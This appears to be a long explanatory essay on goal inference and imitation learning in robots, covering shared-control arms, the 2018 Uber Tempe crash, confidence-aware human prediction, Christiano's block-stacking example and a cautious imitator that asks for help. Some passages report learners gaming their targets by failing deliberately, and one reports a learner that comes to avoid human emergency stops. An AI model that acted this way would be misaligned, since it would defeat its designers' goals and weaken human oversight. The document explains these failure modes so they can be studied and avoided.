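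The program predicted the goal from the joystick, eye movements or both. In 21 of the 47 trials that used both (45%), the program identified the right cup from eye movements within about 20 seconds. In those 21 trials, the robot started moving sideways sooner, and users finished faster and used the joystick less than when the program used only the joystick to predict the goal.

Across all 47 trials, however, adding eye tracking made no significant difference. The good result for the 21 trials is also weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because Aronson and Admoni selected those trials based on the user's eye movements. A user who looks at a cup early may be surer of what to do next, and might have finished quickly anyway.

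Eye tracking alone worked badly. In 35% of the trials in which the program used eye tracking, users looked at neither cup. They may have remembered where the cups were or seen them in their peripheral vision.

A wrong prediction was worse than no prediction. If the user glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved towards it. The user then watched the arm and the cup to avoid knocking it over, and the program counted this as further evidence that the user wanted that cup. When the program used only eye movements as evidence, users found it almost impossible to correct the mistake, because even pushing the joystick all the way towards the other cup did not change the prediction. One user compared the experience to "trying to hold onto a slimy eel".

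Some participants gave up and took the cup the robot was heading for. This was a stronger form of the spreadsheet experts' mistake. A designer who checked only which cup each person took would count these trials as correct predictions, and a program trained on the recordings would treat its own errors as correct examples.

### Adjusting how much to help

A program can also decide how strongly to help. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, a preprint from January 2026, present a system called BRACE that does this. If h is the user's command and w is the command recommended by an automatic expert, the device carries out

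$$a = (1-\gamma)h + \gamma w$$

γ sets how control is split between the user and the expert, from full user control at 0 to full expert control at 1. BRACE learns to choose γ based on the posterior over all the goals and on the situation, such as how close the obstacles are. The level of help can therefore differ between a case with two goals at 50% each and a case with one goal at 50% and five at 10% each, even though the most likely goal has a probability of 50% in both.

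Farhadi and colleagues argue mathematically that the best γ falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles leave less room for error. Their proof assumes that the expert's help is worth more for the true goal than for the average candidate. That assumption fails when every goal calls for the same movement, as with turning the fork, so uncertainty is then no reason to help less. The proof is therefore consistent with the feeding experiment, where users needed strong help at the start.

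BRACE also trains the inference and the help together. The program first learns to estimate the posterior from recorded movements, then adjusts those estimates according to how well the resulting help works. In one comparison, the success rate was 94.9% with this adjustment and 81.5% without it. But the adjusted estimates may no longer be accurate probabilities, so a designer could not safely use them in Horvitz's rule.

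Twelve people tested BRACE by steering a cursor past obstacles to a target. Help started at an average γ of 0.28 and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer.

| Control | Reached the target | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| User sets the level of help | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| IDA, which steps in only when it judges the expert's action better | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

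The evidence for robot arms is weaker, because those tests used simulated users. In one test, the simulated user's commands were the expert's own with random noise added. This tests how well BRACE smooths out shaky steering, but not whether it can cope with an unclear goal. The preprint gives two different figures for BRACE's advantage over IDA in that test, 17.9% and 29.7%. In another test, a simulated arm had to put a cube in one of three similar bins, and BRACE succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with 68% for IDA. None of the tests compared BRACE with hindsight optimisation as a rival method, so they don't show which is better when the goal is unclear.

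A few of the people who used the cursor still preferred to steer without help. Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of the others' satisfaction to the display, which highlighted the program's predicted target and showed how much it was helping. A user who can see a wrong prediction can steer against it immediately. In the eye-tracking study, eight of the twelve participants had not noticed that the robot was responding to their eyes.

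## A pedestrian whose path was misjudged: the 2018 Tempe crash

Someone who shares control of a robot arm can push against it when it heads for the wrong cup. A pedestrian can't correct an automated car this way, so the car has to predict where she is going early enough to stop.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 45 miles per hour, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events to a tenth of a second.

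### How the program predicted paths

The program detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal for that class and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history.

The program usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and predicted that it would stay where it was. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, so the program could predict that she would cross only from her measured movement, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

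Whenever an object's class changed, the program stopped using that object's tracking history. It then had to predict a path based on the new class's usual goal or assume that the object was standing still.

### The last six seconds

The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead of the car.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
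| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
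| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right throughout. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the lane next to the car's, and the program predicted that she would travel along it like a vehicle. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer round her on the right. That would have made sense if she had been standing still, but she was walking that way. The program registered an emergency only when the plan became impossible, 0.3 seconds later.

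The program never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and the NTSB gives two reasons. One passage says this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not consider. Another attributes it to the general difficulty of identifying objects. If the second explanation is right, programming the system to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road would not have been enough, because it would still have classified her as something else.

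### Why the car did not stop

The crash could have been avoided despite the wrong predictions. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had designed the program to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, without alerting the operator during that time. The program would then brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though braking hard would make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

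Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's program was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's system prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the others. It started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but slowing the car gave her time to get out of its way.

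The remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

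Uber's testing unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017, while its competitor Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The company had trained them for this with motorised dummies, but its program's list of goals did not include crossing away from a crosswalk.

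### A missing goal and discarded evidence

Two of the program's faults could affect any goal recogniser. The first is that the true goal was missing from the candidates. None of the classes the program gave Herzberg came with the goal of crossing the road, so more observations could not make that goal more likely. Kautz's plan library similarly lacked the goal of a man who got a gun to hand it in to the police.

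The second fault is that the program discarded good evidence. Herzberg's successive positions showed that she was moving across the road, whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something the program could not identify. A change in the program's label for her was not a good reason to start again, because the sensors were still detecting the same object.

The second fault made the first more harmful. If the program had kept her earlier positions, it could have projected her path without knowing her goal. Without them, it relied on the usual goal for each class it assigned her, and those goals were wrong.

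### Confidence when every candidate is wrong

Uber's program kept switching between wrong answers. A recogniser based on Bayes' rule can instead become almost certain of a single wrong answer.

Suppose an observer considers two goals, A and B, equally likely. The person then takes a step that costs 3 more than the best step towards A and 5 more than the best step towards B. Under noisy rationality, the likelihood of the step is proportional to e^(−3β) for A and e^(−5β) for B. Each must be divided by a normaliser, which makes the probabilities of all possible steps add up to one. If the normalisers are equal, they cancel, and

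$$P(A \mid \text{step}) = \frac{e^{-3\beta}}{e^{-3\beta}+e^{-5\beta}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}}$$

With β fixed at 2, the probability of A is 98%. With β at 0.1, it is 55%.

The step is bad for either goal. At β = 2, someone heading for A would be about 400 times as likely to take the best step as to take this one, and someone heading for B about 22,000 times as likely, so she is probably going somewhere else. But the posterior only reflects that A explains the step less badly than B, so the observer becomes confident in A.

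Always using a low β would avoid this false confidence, but the observer would then learn very little from people who walk straight to a listed goal.

### Inferring β as well as the goal

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, propose that the robot estimate β while it watches the person. They treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains her behaviour and call it "model confidence". A low value may mean that she is acting erratically, or that she has a good reason the model doesn't include.

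The robot considers about ten values of β. If it is also unsure of her goal g, it keeps a probability b for each combination of β and g, and updates it after every step:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta, g) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t; \beta, g)\; b_t(\beta, g)$$

Here x_t is her position at time t and u_t is the step she takes from it.

Suppose there are four possible steps in the example. For each goal, their costs exceed that of the best step by 0, 1, 3 and 5, but the order differs between the goals. The observer starts with equal probabilities for β = 2 and β = 0.1. After the odd step, the probability of β = 2 falls from 50% to about 0.5%, because a step this bad for both goals would be very rare if β were 2. The probability of A is now 55% instead of 98%.

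A low β also spreads out the robot's prediction of the person's future positions, so the robot leaves more room around her. If she starts walking directly towards a listed goal again, the estimate of β rises and the prediction narrows. The method gradually reduces the weight of old observations, because the model may fit her behaviour better at some times than at others.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. The drone rejected any position in its plan where the predicted probability of a collision was above 1%. They compared this drone with two others that used fixed values of β, 0.05 and 10.

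| What the person did | Distance from the person | Time the drone took |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a goal the drone knew | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Walked round a coffee spill the drone did not know about | Greatest when the drone inferred β | Shortest when the drone inferred β |
| Visited two known goals, then walked to an unlisted one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter when the drone inferred β |

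In the spill test, the drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the one that inferred β. This is surprising, because the fixed-β drone predicted that people might go almost anywhere. Its prediction may have spread the probability over so many places that few exceeded the 1% limit. If so, a very uncertain prediction could make a robot less careful.

The people in the recordings could not react to the drone, so the tests don't show how the method works when a person and a robot respond to each other. The method also can't identify the missing goal. If a program discarded a person's history whenever it reclassified her, as Uber's did, it would have to start estimating β again each time.

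### A robot arm that withholds help

Shared control has the same problem when a user wants something that isn't on the robot's list. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) use an estimate of β to decide how much a robot arm should help. For each known goal, they work out the extra cost of the user's path by the same comparison as Mirroring. In its simplest form, the estimate is

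$$\hat\beta = \frac{tk}{2\Delta}$$

where Δ is the extra cost, t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in each command. A small extra cost per step gives a high estimate. The robot finds the most likely goal and gives the user's command a weight of 1/β̂, up to a maximum of 1. With an estimate of 4, the user has a quarter of the control. With an estimate of 1 or less, the user has all of it.

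In one test, the arm followed the best path to a goal the robot did not know. The posterior for one of the known goals quickly rose to almost 1, so a robot relying on the posterior would have taken full control and gone to the wrong place. The estimate of β stayed low for every known goal, which would have left the user in control.

Eleven people then steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. When the robot knew the goal, the new method worked about as well as a standard method that blends the user's commands with the robot's. When the user wanted to reach a goal the robot didn't know, or to pour from a cup, which it had not learned to do, the new method led to smaller errors and less effort than blending. Its results in these cases were about the same as with no help, as expected, because the robot had stopped helping.

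The blending method scored better on one measure of efficiency in the pouring task. It had forced users smoothly towards the wrong goal and prevented them from pouring.

When no known goal fits, Zurek and colleagues have the robot arm ask the user to teach it the new task. After five demonstrations from each user, the arm reduced the effort needed for both tasks, but reduced errors only in pouring. The robot can also mistake very erratic steering towards a known object for a new goal, and may then withhold help when the user needs it most.

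### The cost of caution

A robot that avoids every place a person might go may be unable to move. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and "liveness", the ability to get anything done. Designers must choose an acceptable risk of collision, and the resulting guarantee is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

The trade-off gets harder with more people. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the method to several robots and people. According to *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026), slow predictions meant that robots in such demonstrations had to move slowly, with no more than two people nearby. The 2026 version runs on a graphics processor and can update its predictions for one person about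 125 times a second.

Lu and colleagues tested it with up to five people in a room measuring 9.6 by 5.4 metres. At first, the robot was too cautious because the predictions filled most of the free space. They fixed this by assuming that anyone the camera saw standing still would not suddenly walk fast. This assumption gave the robot room to move, but it ruled out something people sometimes do. The robot still had some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and differences between the model and people's actual behaviour.

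Their program also resets its beliefs about a person's goal and β when she leaves a goal she has reached. This discards evidence, as Uber's program did, but with better reason, because her earlier steps were directed at a goal she has already reached and she is now probably going somewhere else.

Before Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it changed both of the faulty parts of its program. It added crossing away from a crosswalk to the possible goals for pedestrians, and it made the program keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the program brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in the car. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, a new version of the program identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original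 moment of impact and braked in time.

These changes could have caused more needless braking, which Uber had introduced the delay to avoid. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. Those results don't show how often the same program would brake unnecessarily at 45 miles per hour, or how other companies' cars handle the problem today.

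## A block-stacking robot that learns to fail

Uber's program wrongly predicted where a pedestrian was going. A machine that only copies people can do what they do without inferring their goals. In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says the attraction of such a "copycat" is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would. But he argues that this approach fails when the machine can't do exactly what the person does.

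In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. Christiano claims that by many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

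### Checking the claim

There are three possible outcomes: a quick stack, a slow stack and a collapse. One common way to compare two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If R(x) is the probability that the robot produces outcome x and H(x) is the probability that the human does, the divergence of the robot from the human is

$$D(R \,\|\, H) = \sum_x R(x)\,\ln\frac{R(x)}{H(x)}$$

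For a robot that always fails, this divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3. It is infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the human never does. If we swap R and H, the divergence is infinite for every robot here, because none can produce the human's quick stack.

| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | Robot always stacks slowly |
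|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence of robot from human | 3.0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Divergence of human from robot | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Chance that one robot trial matches one human trial | 5% | 0.25% | 0% |

Total variation is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. It determines how well a judge could tell the robot from the human after watching one trial. The judge would be right 97.5% of the time with either of the first two robots and always right with the third.

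Christiano's claim is therefore correct for two of these measures. He doesn't say which direction of the divergence he means, and the other direction doesn't settle whether the claim is correct. He also says that the robot is hardest to distinguish from the human when it always fails, but on a single trial, a robot that fails 5% of the time is equally hard to distinguish.

Both directions of the divergence matter in practice. According to *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), behavioural cloning minimises the divergence of the human from the robot, while GAIL minimises the divergence of the robot from the human, the direction that favours constant failure. Real systems compare individual actions or situations instead of whole attempts, so the table doesn't exactly predict their behaviour.

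The answer also depends on how the outcomes are described. If the record shows only whether the blocks ended up stacked, slow and quick stacks count as the same outcome. The closest imitator then stacks the blocks 95% of the time and still deliberately knocks them over the other 5%. This robot is far more useful, but whoever left speed out of the record had already decided that speed was not part of the goal.

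### Aiming at the outcome instead

Christiano suggests that the robot should maximise an objective instead of matching the human's behaviour. It could use inverse reinforcement learning to work out which outcomes the person wanted, or it could choose the actions that a human rater scores highest for reproducing the intended behaviour. Both options require the program or the rater to know what the person was trying to do, a problem that copying seemed to avoid.

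The person let the pile collapse 5% of the time and never stacked slowly. An observer who treated each outcome as a noisily rational choice would conclude that the person preferred a collapse to stacking slowly. To avoid this conclusion, the observer has to go beyond the record and either treat the collapse as an accident or assume that the person cares separately about whether the blocks are stacked and how long it takes. These are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

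The original guarantee is also lost, because the person never stacks the blocks slowly. Christiano thinks maximisation is the only response that researchers really understand, but it has its own problems, so he also wants to repair direct imitation.

A robot whose body differs from its teacher's has the same difficulty as the slow block-stacker. In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) had a wheeled robot learn household tasks, such as putting food in an oven, from one video of a person. Their program splits the video into segments in which one thing changes, such as a drawer going from closed to open. The robot takes that change as its goal and tries movements and grips near the human's until it succeeds.

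The robots attempted each of seven tasks five times. A robot that copied the human's movements directly never finished a task, while SafeMimic finished each task in at least 40% of its attempts. About 13% of the direct copier's actions were unsafe, compared with 0.6% of SafeMimic's. The improvement in safety came from a separate program that predicts collisions and other mishaps, since direct copying with the same program was just as safe. When SafeMimic finds no safe way forward, it reverses its last movement and tries another. But it can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping and breaking a plate.

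### Learning from people who only fail

Christiano's robot had a teacher who usually succeeded. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, asked what a robot could learn from people who hadn't succeeded. In a 2011 workshop paper, *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, they cite Meltzoff's toddlers as an inspiration and assume that the person is attempting the task and tries to correct mistakes between attempts. Parts of a movement that are similar across several failed attempts are probably right. Where the attempts differ, all of them are probably wrong, and the spread between them suggests how far to search.

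*Donut as I do* (2011) introduced a method that makes the robot less likely to choose the average demonstrated speed than the speeds on either side of it. On a graph, the probability curve has a dip in the middle, like a slice through a doughnut. The dip almost disappears where the demonstrations agree, so the robot copies them. It deepens as they vary more, and the robot then tries speeds further from the average.

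In one test, the robot had to flip a foam block so that it stood on end. In another, it had to launch a ball into a basket with a catapult. It began with two failed demonstrations of each task and succeeded after an average of 4.2 attempts with the block and 6.7 with the basket.

Both tasks involved a single joint, and the method didn't extend well to harder tasks. In an abstract task with four settings and only one correct combination, the best approach overall was to search near the person's last attempt, which took between 45 and almost 65,000 tries depending on whose failures the search started from. Grollman and Billard concluded that the robot would need more help, such as a person telling it whether each attempt was better or worse than the last.

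The robot also never worked out what the person was trying to do. It used trial and error, varying the movement until a human observer saw it succeed and stopped it. Meltzoff had found no sign of trial and error in the toddlers he studied.

In a later experiment, 13 people used a joypad to make a robot launch a ball and hit it with a bat. They succeeded in 53 of 266 trials. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard found that when the robot had to find two settings, it learned faster starting from five human attempts than from five random ones. Human attempts gave little advantage when it had only one setting to find. The robot also relied on earlier human successes, which provided its measure of a good attempt.

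Other methods contrast failures with successes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a version of inverse reinforcement learning by Shiarlis and colleagues that favours behaviour similar to the successful demonstrations and different from the failed ones. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that someone has to label each demonstration as a success or a failure.

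A failed run usually contains many correct steps, so an agent shouldn't learn to avoid everything in it. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) addresses this by instructing a language model to review an agent's past runs. The instructions tell it to find the earliest critical mistake in a failed run, use near misses to identify missing actions, and use severe failures to identify errors to avoid. Identifying missing actions is closer to what the toddlers did, because it requires some idea of what the run was meant to achieve.

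### Recordings that stop early

A robot can also learn to stop partway through a task from demonstrations that contain no mistakes. Suppose it has 100 recordings of a person carrying a pan of boiling water from the stove to the sink, a task with ten steps. Forty of the recordings end after step six, when the person is halfway across the room, because the camera's memory is full.

If the training program treats the end of a recording as an action called "stop", the robot will learn to stop there. Behavioural cloning commonly minimises log-loss, which penalises the robot for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator did. If p is the probability of stopping after step six, the relevant part of the loss is

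$$-40\ln p - 60\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at p = 0.4, so the robot abandons 40% of its attempts in the middle of the room. Interruptions spread over the whole task have a similar effect. If 5% of the remaining recordings end after each of the first nine steps, the robot will finish only 63% of the time.

The remedy is to treat whatever follows the cut as missing data. The 40 short recordings still help teach the first six steps, but they provide no evidence about what comes next. The first term disappears from the loss, the best value of p becomes zero, and the robot always continues to step seven.

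Treating the rest of a cut-off recording as missing is right only if the cut had nothing to do with the task. If the demonstrator stopped because the water was about to spill, stopping was part of the skill, and removing the stop teaches the robot to carry on. The recording may look the same in both cases, so someone needs to note why it ended. If all 100 recordings stop after step six, treating the rest as missing leaves the robot with no examples of step seven, and it would have to infer the goal to continue.

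Stopping halfway is sometimes worse than never starting. A half-loaded dishwasher does little harm, but a robot that stops while holding a pan of boiling water is more dangerous than a pan left on the stove. By Horvitz's rule, a robot that abandons 40% of its attempts should start only if the harm from stopping halfway is less than 1.5 times the benefit of finishing. A designer could reduce that harm by giving the robot a safe way to stop, such as putting the pan on the nearest counter.

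Inconsistent endings occur in the data that researchers use today. *PermVLA* (2026) examined all 41 demonstrations of one object-placing task in LIBERO, a collection of robot training data. In three, the last command was to close the gripper, although the robot has to open it to let go. The other 38 continued for a median of only nine steps after the final command to open. *PermVLA* hypothesizes that such endings could blur the difference between bringing an object to the right place and putting it down. It recommends recording the release, the arm's withdrawal and a short period while the object settles.

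Software agents could learn the same habit. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes log-loss imitation of a stronger model as a common way to train agents that use a computer's command line. If the stronger model's run ended at a time limit and the training data marked it as finished, the agent could learn to stop there. Stopping after deleting an old file but before writing its replacement would leave things worse than if the agent had done nothing.

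Reinforcement learning has a related problem. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can interrupt a machine by pressing an emergency stop. If the learning program treats the interruption as the true end of the task, it assumes that no further reward was possible. The machine then learns to avoid interruptions above all else, and its success rate collapses, even when the interruption itself carries no penalty. The solution is to treat the interruption as a break in the recording and keep estimating how much reward the machine could still have earned.

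### Missing actions and misleading results

A recording can cover a whole task and still leave out information. A video of someone lifting a cup shows how her arm moves but not how much force she uses. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (Sun and Ma, 2019) presents AGAIL, a method for demonstrations that record every situation but only some of the actions. It adapts GAIL so that the program trained alongside the imitator compares only situations, and another program rewards the imitator for matching the actions that were recorded.

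Sun and Ma deleted actions at random from demonstrations of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

| Task | No actions missing | 25% missing | 50% missing | 75% missing | All missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 18 | 197 | 194 | 198 | 188 |
| Hopping on one leg | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 2,700 | 2,600 |
| Walking on two legs | 2,300 | 2,600 | 2,300 | 2,200 | 2,000 |
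| Controlling a humanoid body | 586 | 571 | 549 | 542 | 545 |

Missing actions did little harm, and in the first two tasks the method did worst when no actions were missing. Sun and Ma suggest that the demonstrating program's training was unstable on these tasks, so its actions were poor examples to copy. The results are encouraging for records with missing actions, but the tasks suited the method because the score depended mainly on the situations reached, and the record included all of them. AGAIL therefore doesn't address recordings that stop before the task is finished.

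Even a complete record can mislead an observer about which results the person wanted. Someone who wants to cook moves a box of crackers into the storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. She may have wanted the box in storage, or it may just have been in her way. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) uses the path of the box to decide between these explanations. The method applies inverse planning to each object the person moves, so it calculates how efficient the box's path would be as a way to put the box in storage and as a way to clear a route for the bowl.

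The researchers tested the method on 96 videos of people cooking in a mock kitchen. In each video, an object blocked one of the steps. The method identified the complete goal correctly 47% of the time. A program that treated every result the person achieved as intended was correct 24% of the time. One that looked only at the final state of the kitchen was never correct, because it always included results that nobody had wanted. In a demonstration in a real kitchen, a robot cooked the food and left a sugar box where it was, although the person in the video had moved hers.

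The method still got some part of the goal wrong in more than half of the tests. It also assumes that the demonstrator moves things in a way that makes her purpose clear. If she habitually puts boxes away neatly while clearing a space, the robot could mistake her tidiness for part of the task.

### What the pilots never did

A demonstration can be complete, successful and free of distractions, and still omit information the machine needs. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a "linear rocket" in two posts titled *Goal completion*. The rocket moves along a line to a space station and must arrive with zero speed. Each turn, it can change its speed by up to 3 in either direction. The program controlling the rocket is given the goal of arriving as soon as possible and has to infer the rest from recordings of human pilots.

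Changing speed by 2 makes passengers uncomfortable, and changing it by 3 kills them. The pilots know this, so they never change speed by more than 1, but the program has no information about these effects. In the second post's example, the station is 36 squares away.

| Largest change of speed allowed | Fewest turns needed | Effect on passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | None |
| 2 | 9 | Discomfort |
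| 3 | 7 | Death |

Armstrong sets the true penalties at 1 for each turn, 10 for each change of 2 and 1,000 for each change of 3. From the pilots' twelve-turn route, the program can infer that larger changes carry some penalty, but not how much. Since the fastest route saves only five turns, a program that inferred a penalty of 6 for every change of 2 or 3 would fly this route exactly as the pilots do.

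If the rocket is carrying urgent medical supplies, and the penalty for each turn of delay is 100 instead of 1, the right decision is to accept some discomfort and arrive in nine turns. The program would take seven turns and kill the passengers, because nothing in the recordings distinguished a change of 3 from a change of 2.

More recordings of ordinary flights would not help. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) lists demonstrations that resemble earlier ones as a common teaching failure, because the learner gains little or nothing from them. Armstrong proposes showing the program how pilots fly in an emergency, or directly telling it the trade-off between discomfort and death. The program could also ask people about that trade-off.

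The first post adds a simpler case. The program's description of the world includes whether the passenger is alive and whether a pair of dice is still attached to the windscreen. The dice fall off if the rocket overshoots the station. In every recording, the passenger stays alive and the dice stay on. The program cannot tell from these recordings that the passenger's survival matters and the dice do not.

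The program may also have no way to represent what the pilots care about. In another version, Armstrong removes the deadly option and leaves discomfort out of the program's description of the world. Under a standard method, the program has to match the pilots' average results, with later results counting for less. If results count for 1% less with each turn, the program can match the average by flying the uncomfortable nine-turn route on 97% of trips and never docking on the other 3%. Like Christiano's robot, it would meet its target by behaving in a way nobody wanted.

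One reader objected that this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a hint about the goal, and that it would be more natural to treat whatever people say as evidence of what they want. Armstrong agreed that the reader's approach would be right for a program with unlimited computing power, but hoped that a partial goal would help programs with less.

A clone of the pilots would at least keep the passengers alive on the emergency flight, because it would take the usual twelve turns. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that each of a robot's actions affects the situations it meets next, so even accurate copying can fail if the demonstrations don't cover those situations. If a fault pushed the rocket to a speed that no pilot had reached, the clone would have no example to follow, and nothing in its training would rule out a change of 3.

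## An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

An imitator safer than a clone would hand over the controls at a speed that no rocket pilot had reached, because it would detect that it can't predict what the pilots would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such an imitator and proves limits on how often it asks for help and on how much it can raise the probability of an event that the demonstrator would rarely cause.

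Earlier proofs about imitation learning assume that the machine can practise a task repeatedly from a fresh start. But a driving program with only one car can't start afresh after a crash, and a program that writes to a company's customers can't restart a damaged relationship. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose therefore learns on the job, from a demonstrator who stays available.

### How it decides whether to ask

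The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model assigns a probability to every action she might take next, given everything that has happened so far. When she acts, the imitator updates the probability of each model by Bayes' rule. It does not learn from its own actions, for the same reason that the shared-control arm learned only from the joystick.

At each step, the imitator ranks all the models by posterior probability and uses a model only if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and every model ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller value lets the imitator use more models.

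The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. If the models disagree, these figures add up to less than one, and the imitator spends the remainder on asking the demonstrator to act. If h is the history so far and π(a | h) is the probability that model π gives to action a, the probability of asking is

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi\ \text{leading}} \pi(a \mid h)$$

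Suppose the rocket is going faster than in any recording, and the imitator has two leading models of the pilot. The early-braking model gives a 90% chance that she will slow down now and a 10% chance that she will keep her speed. The late-braking model gives a 20% chance that she will slow down and an 80% chance that she will keep her speed.

| | Slow down | Keep speed | Ask the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
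| Early-braking model | 90% | 10% | |
| Late-braking model | 20% | 80% | |
| What the imitator does | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Final result if the pilot brakes early | 83% | 17% | |
| Final result if the pilot brakes late | 34% | 66% | |

The last two rows include what the pilot does when asked. An imitator that averaged the two models with equal weights would keep its speed 45% of the time and never ask. If the pilot is an early braker, that is 4.5 times as often as she would, compared with 1.7 times for the imitator that asks.

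Suppose α is 0.001, the two models start with equal weights, and the pilot slows down each of the first five times the imitator asks her. The late-braking model then drops out of the leading group. From then on, the imitator handles this situation without asking and slows down 90% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she decides which of four features the restaurant should have, such as a Michelin star. For each client, she includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 531,441 possible models of her. A client quits when the recommendations fit someone else's habits more than 100 times better than the client's own wishes.

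In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked the employee about 487 times per run, and no client quit. That is 1.5% of the time steps but about 4% of the expected requests, because nobody wanted a restaurant at most time steps. The test was easy, since the true employee was on the list of models and each model was only a set of twelve numbers.

### What the theorems guarantee

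Let w be the weight the imitator gives to the true model of the demonstrator before seeing her act. The probability that this model ever drops out of the leading group is at most α/w. In the rocket example, this bound is 0.001/0.5, or 0.2%. The true model could drop out if a pilot who usually brakes late slowed down five times in a row by chance.

The theorem on asking limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, over the imitator's whole unending life. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

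$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\right] \le S, \qquad S = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

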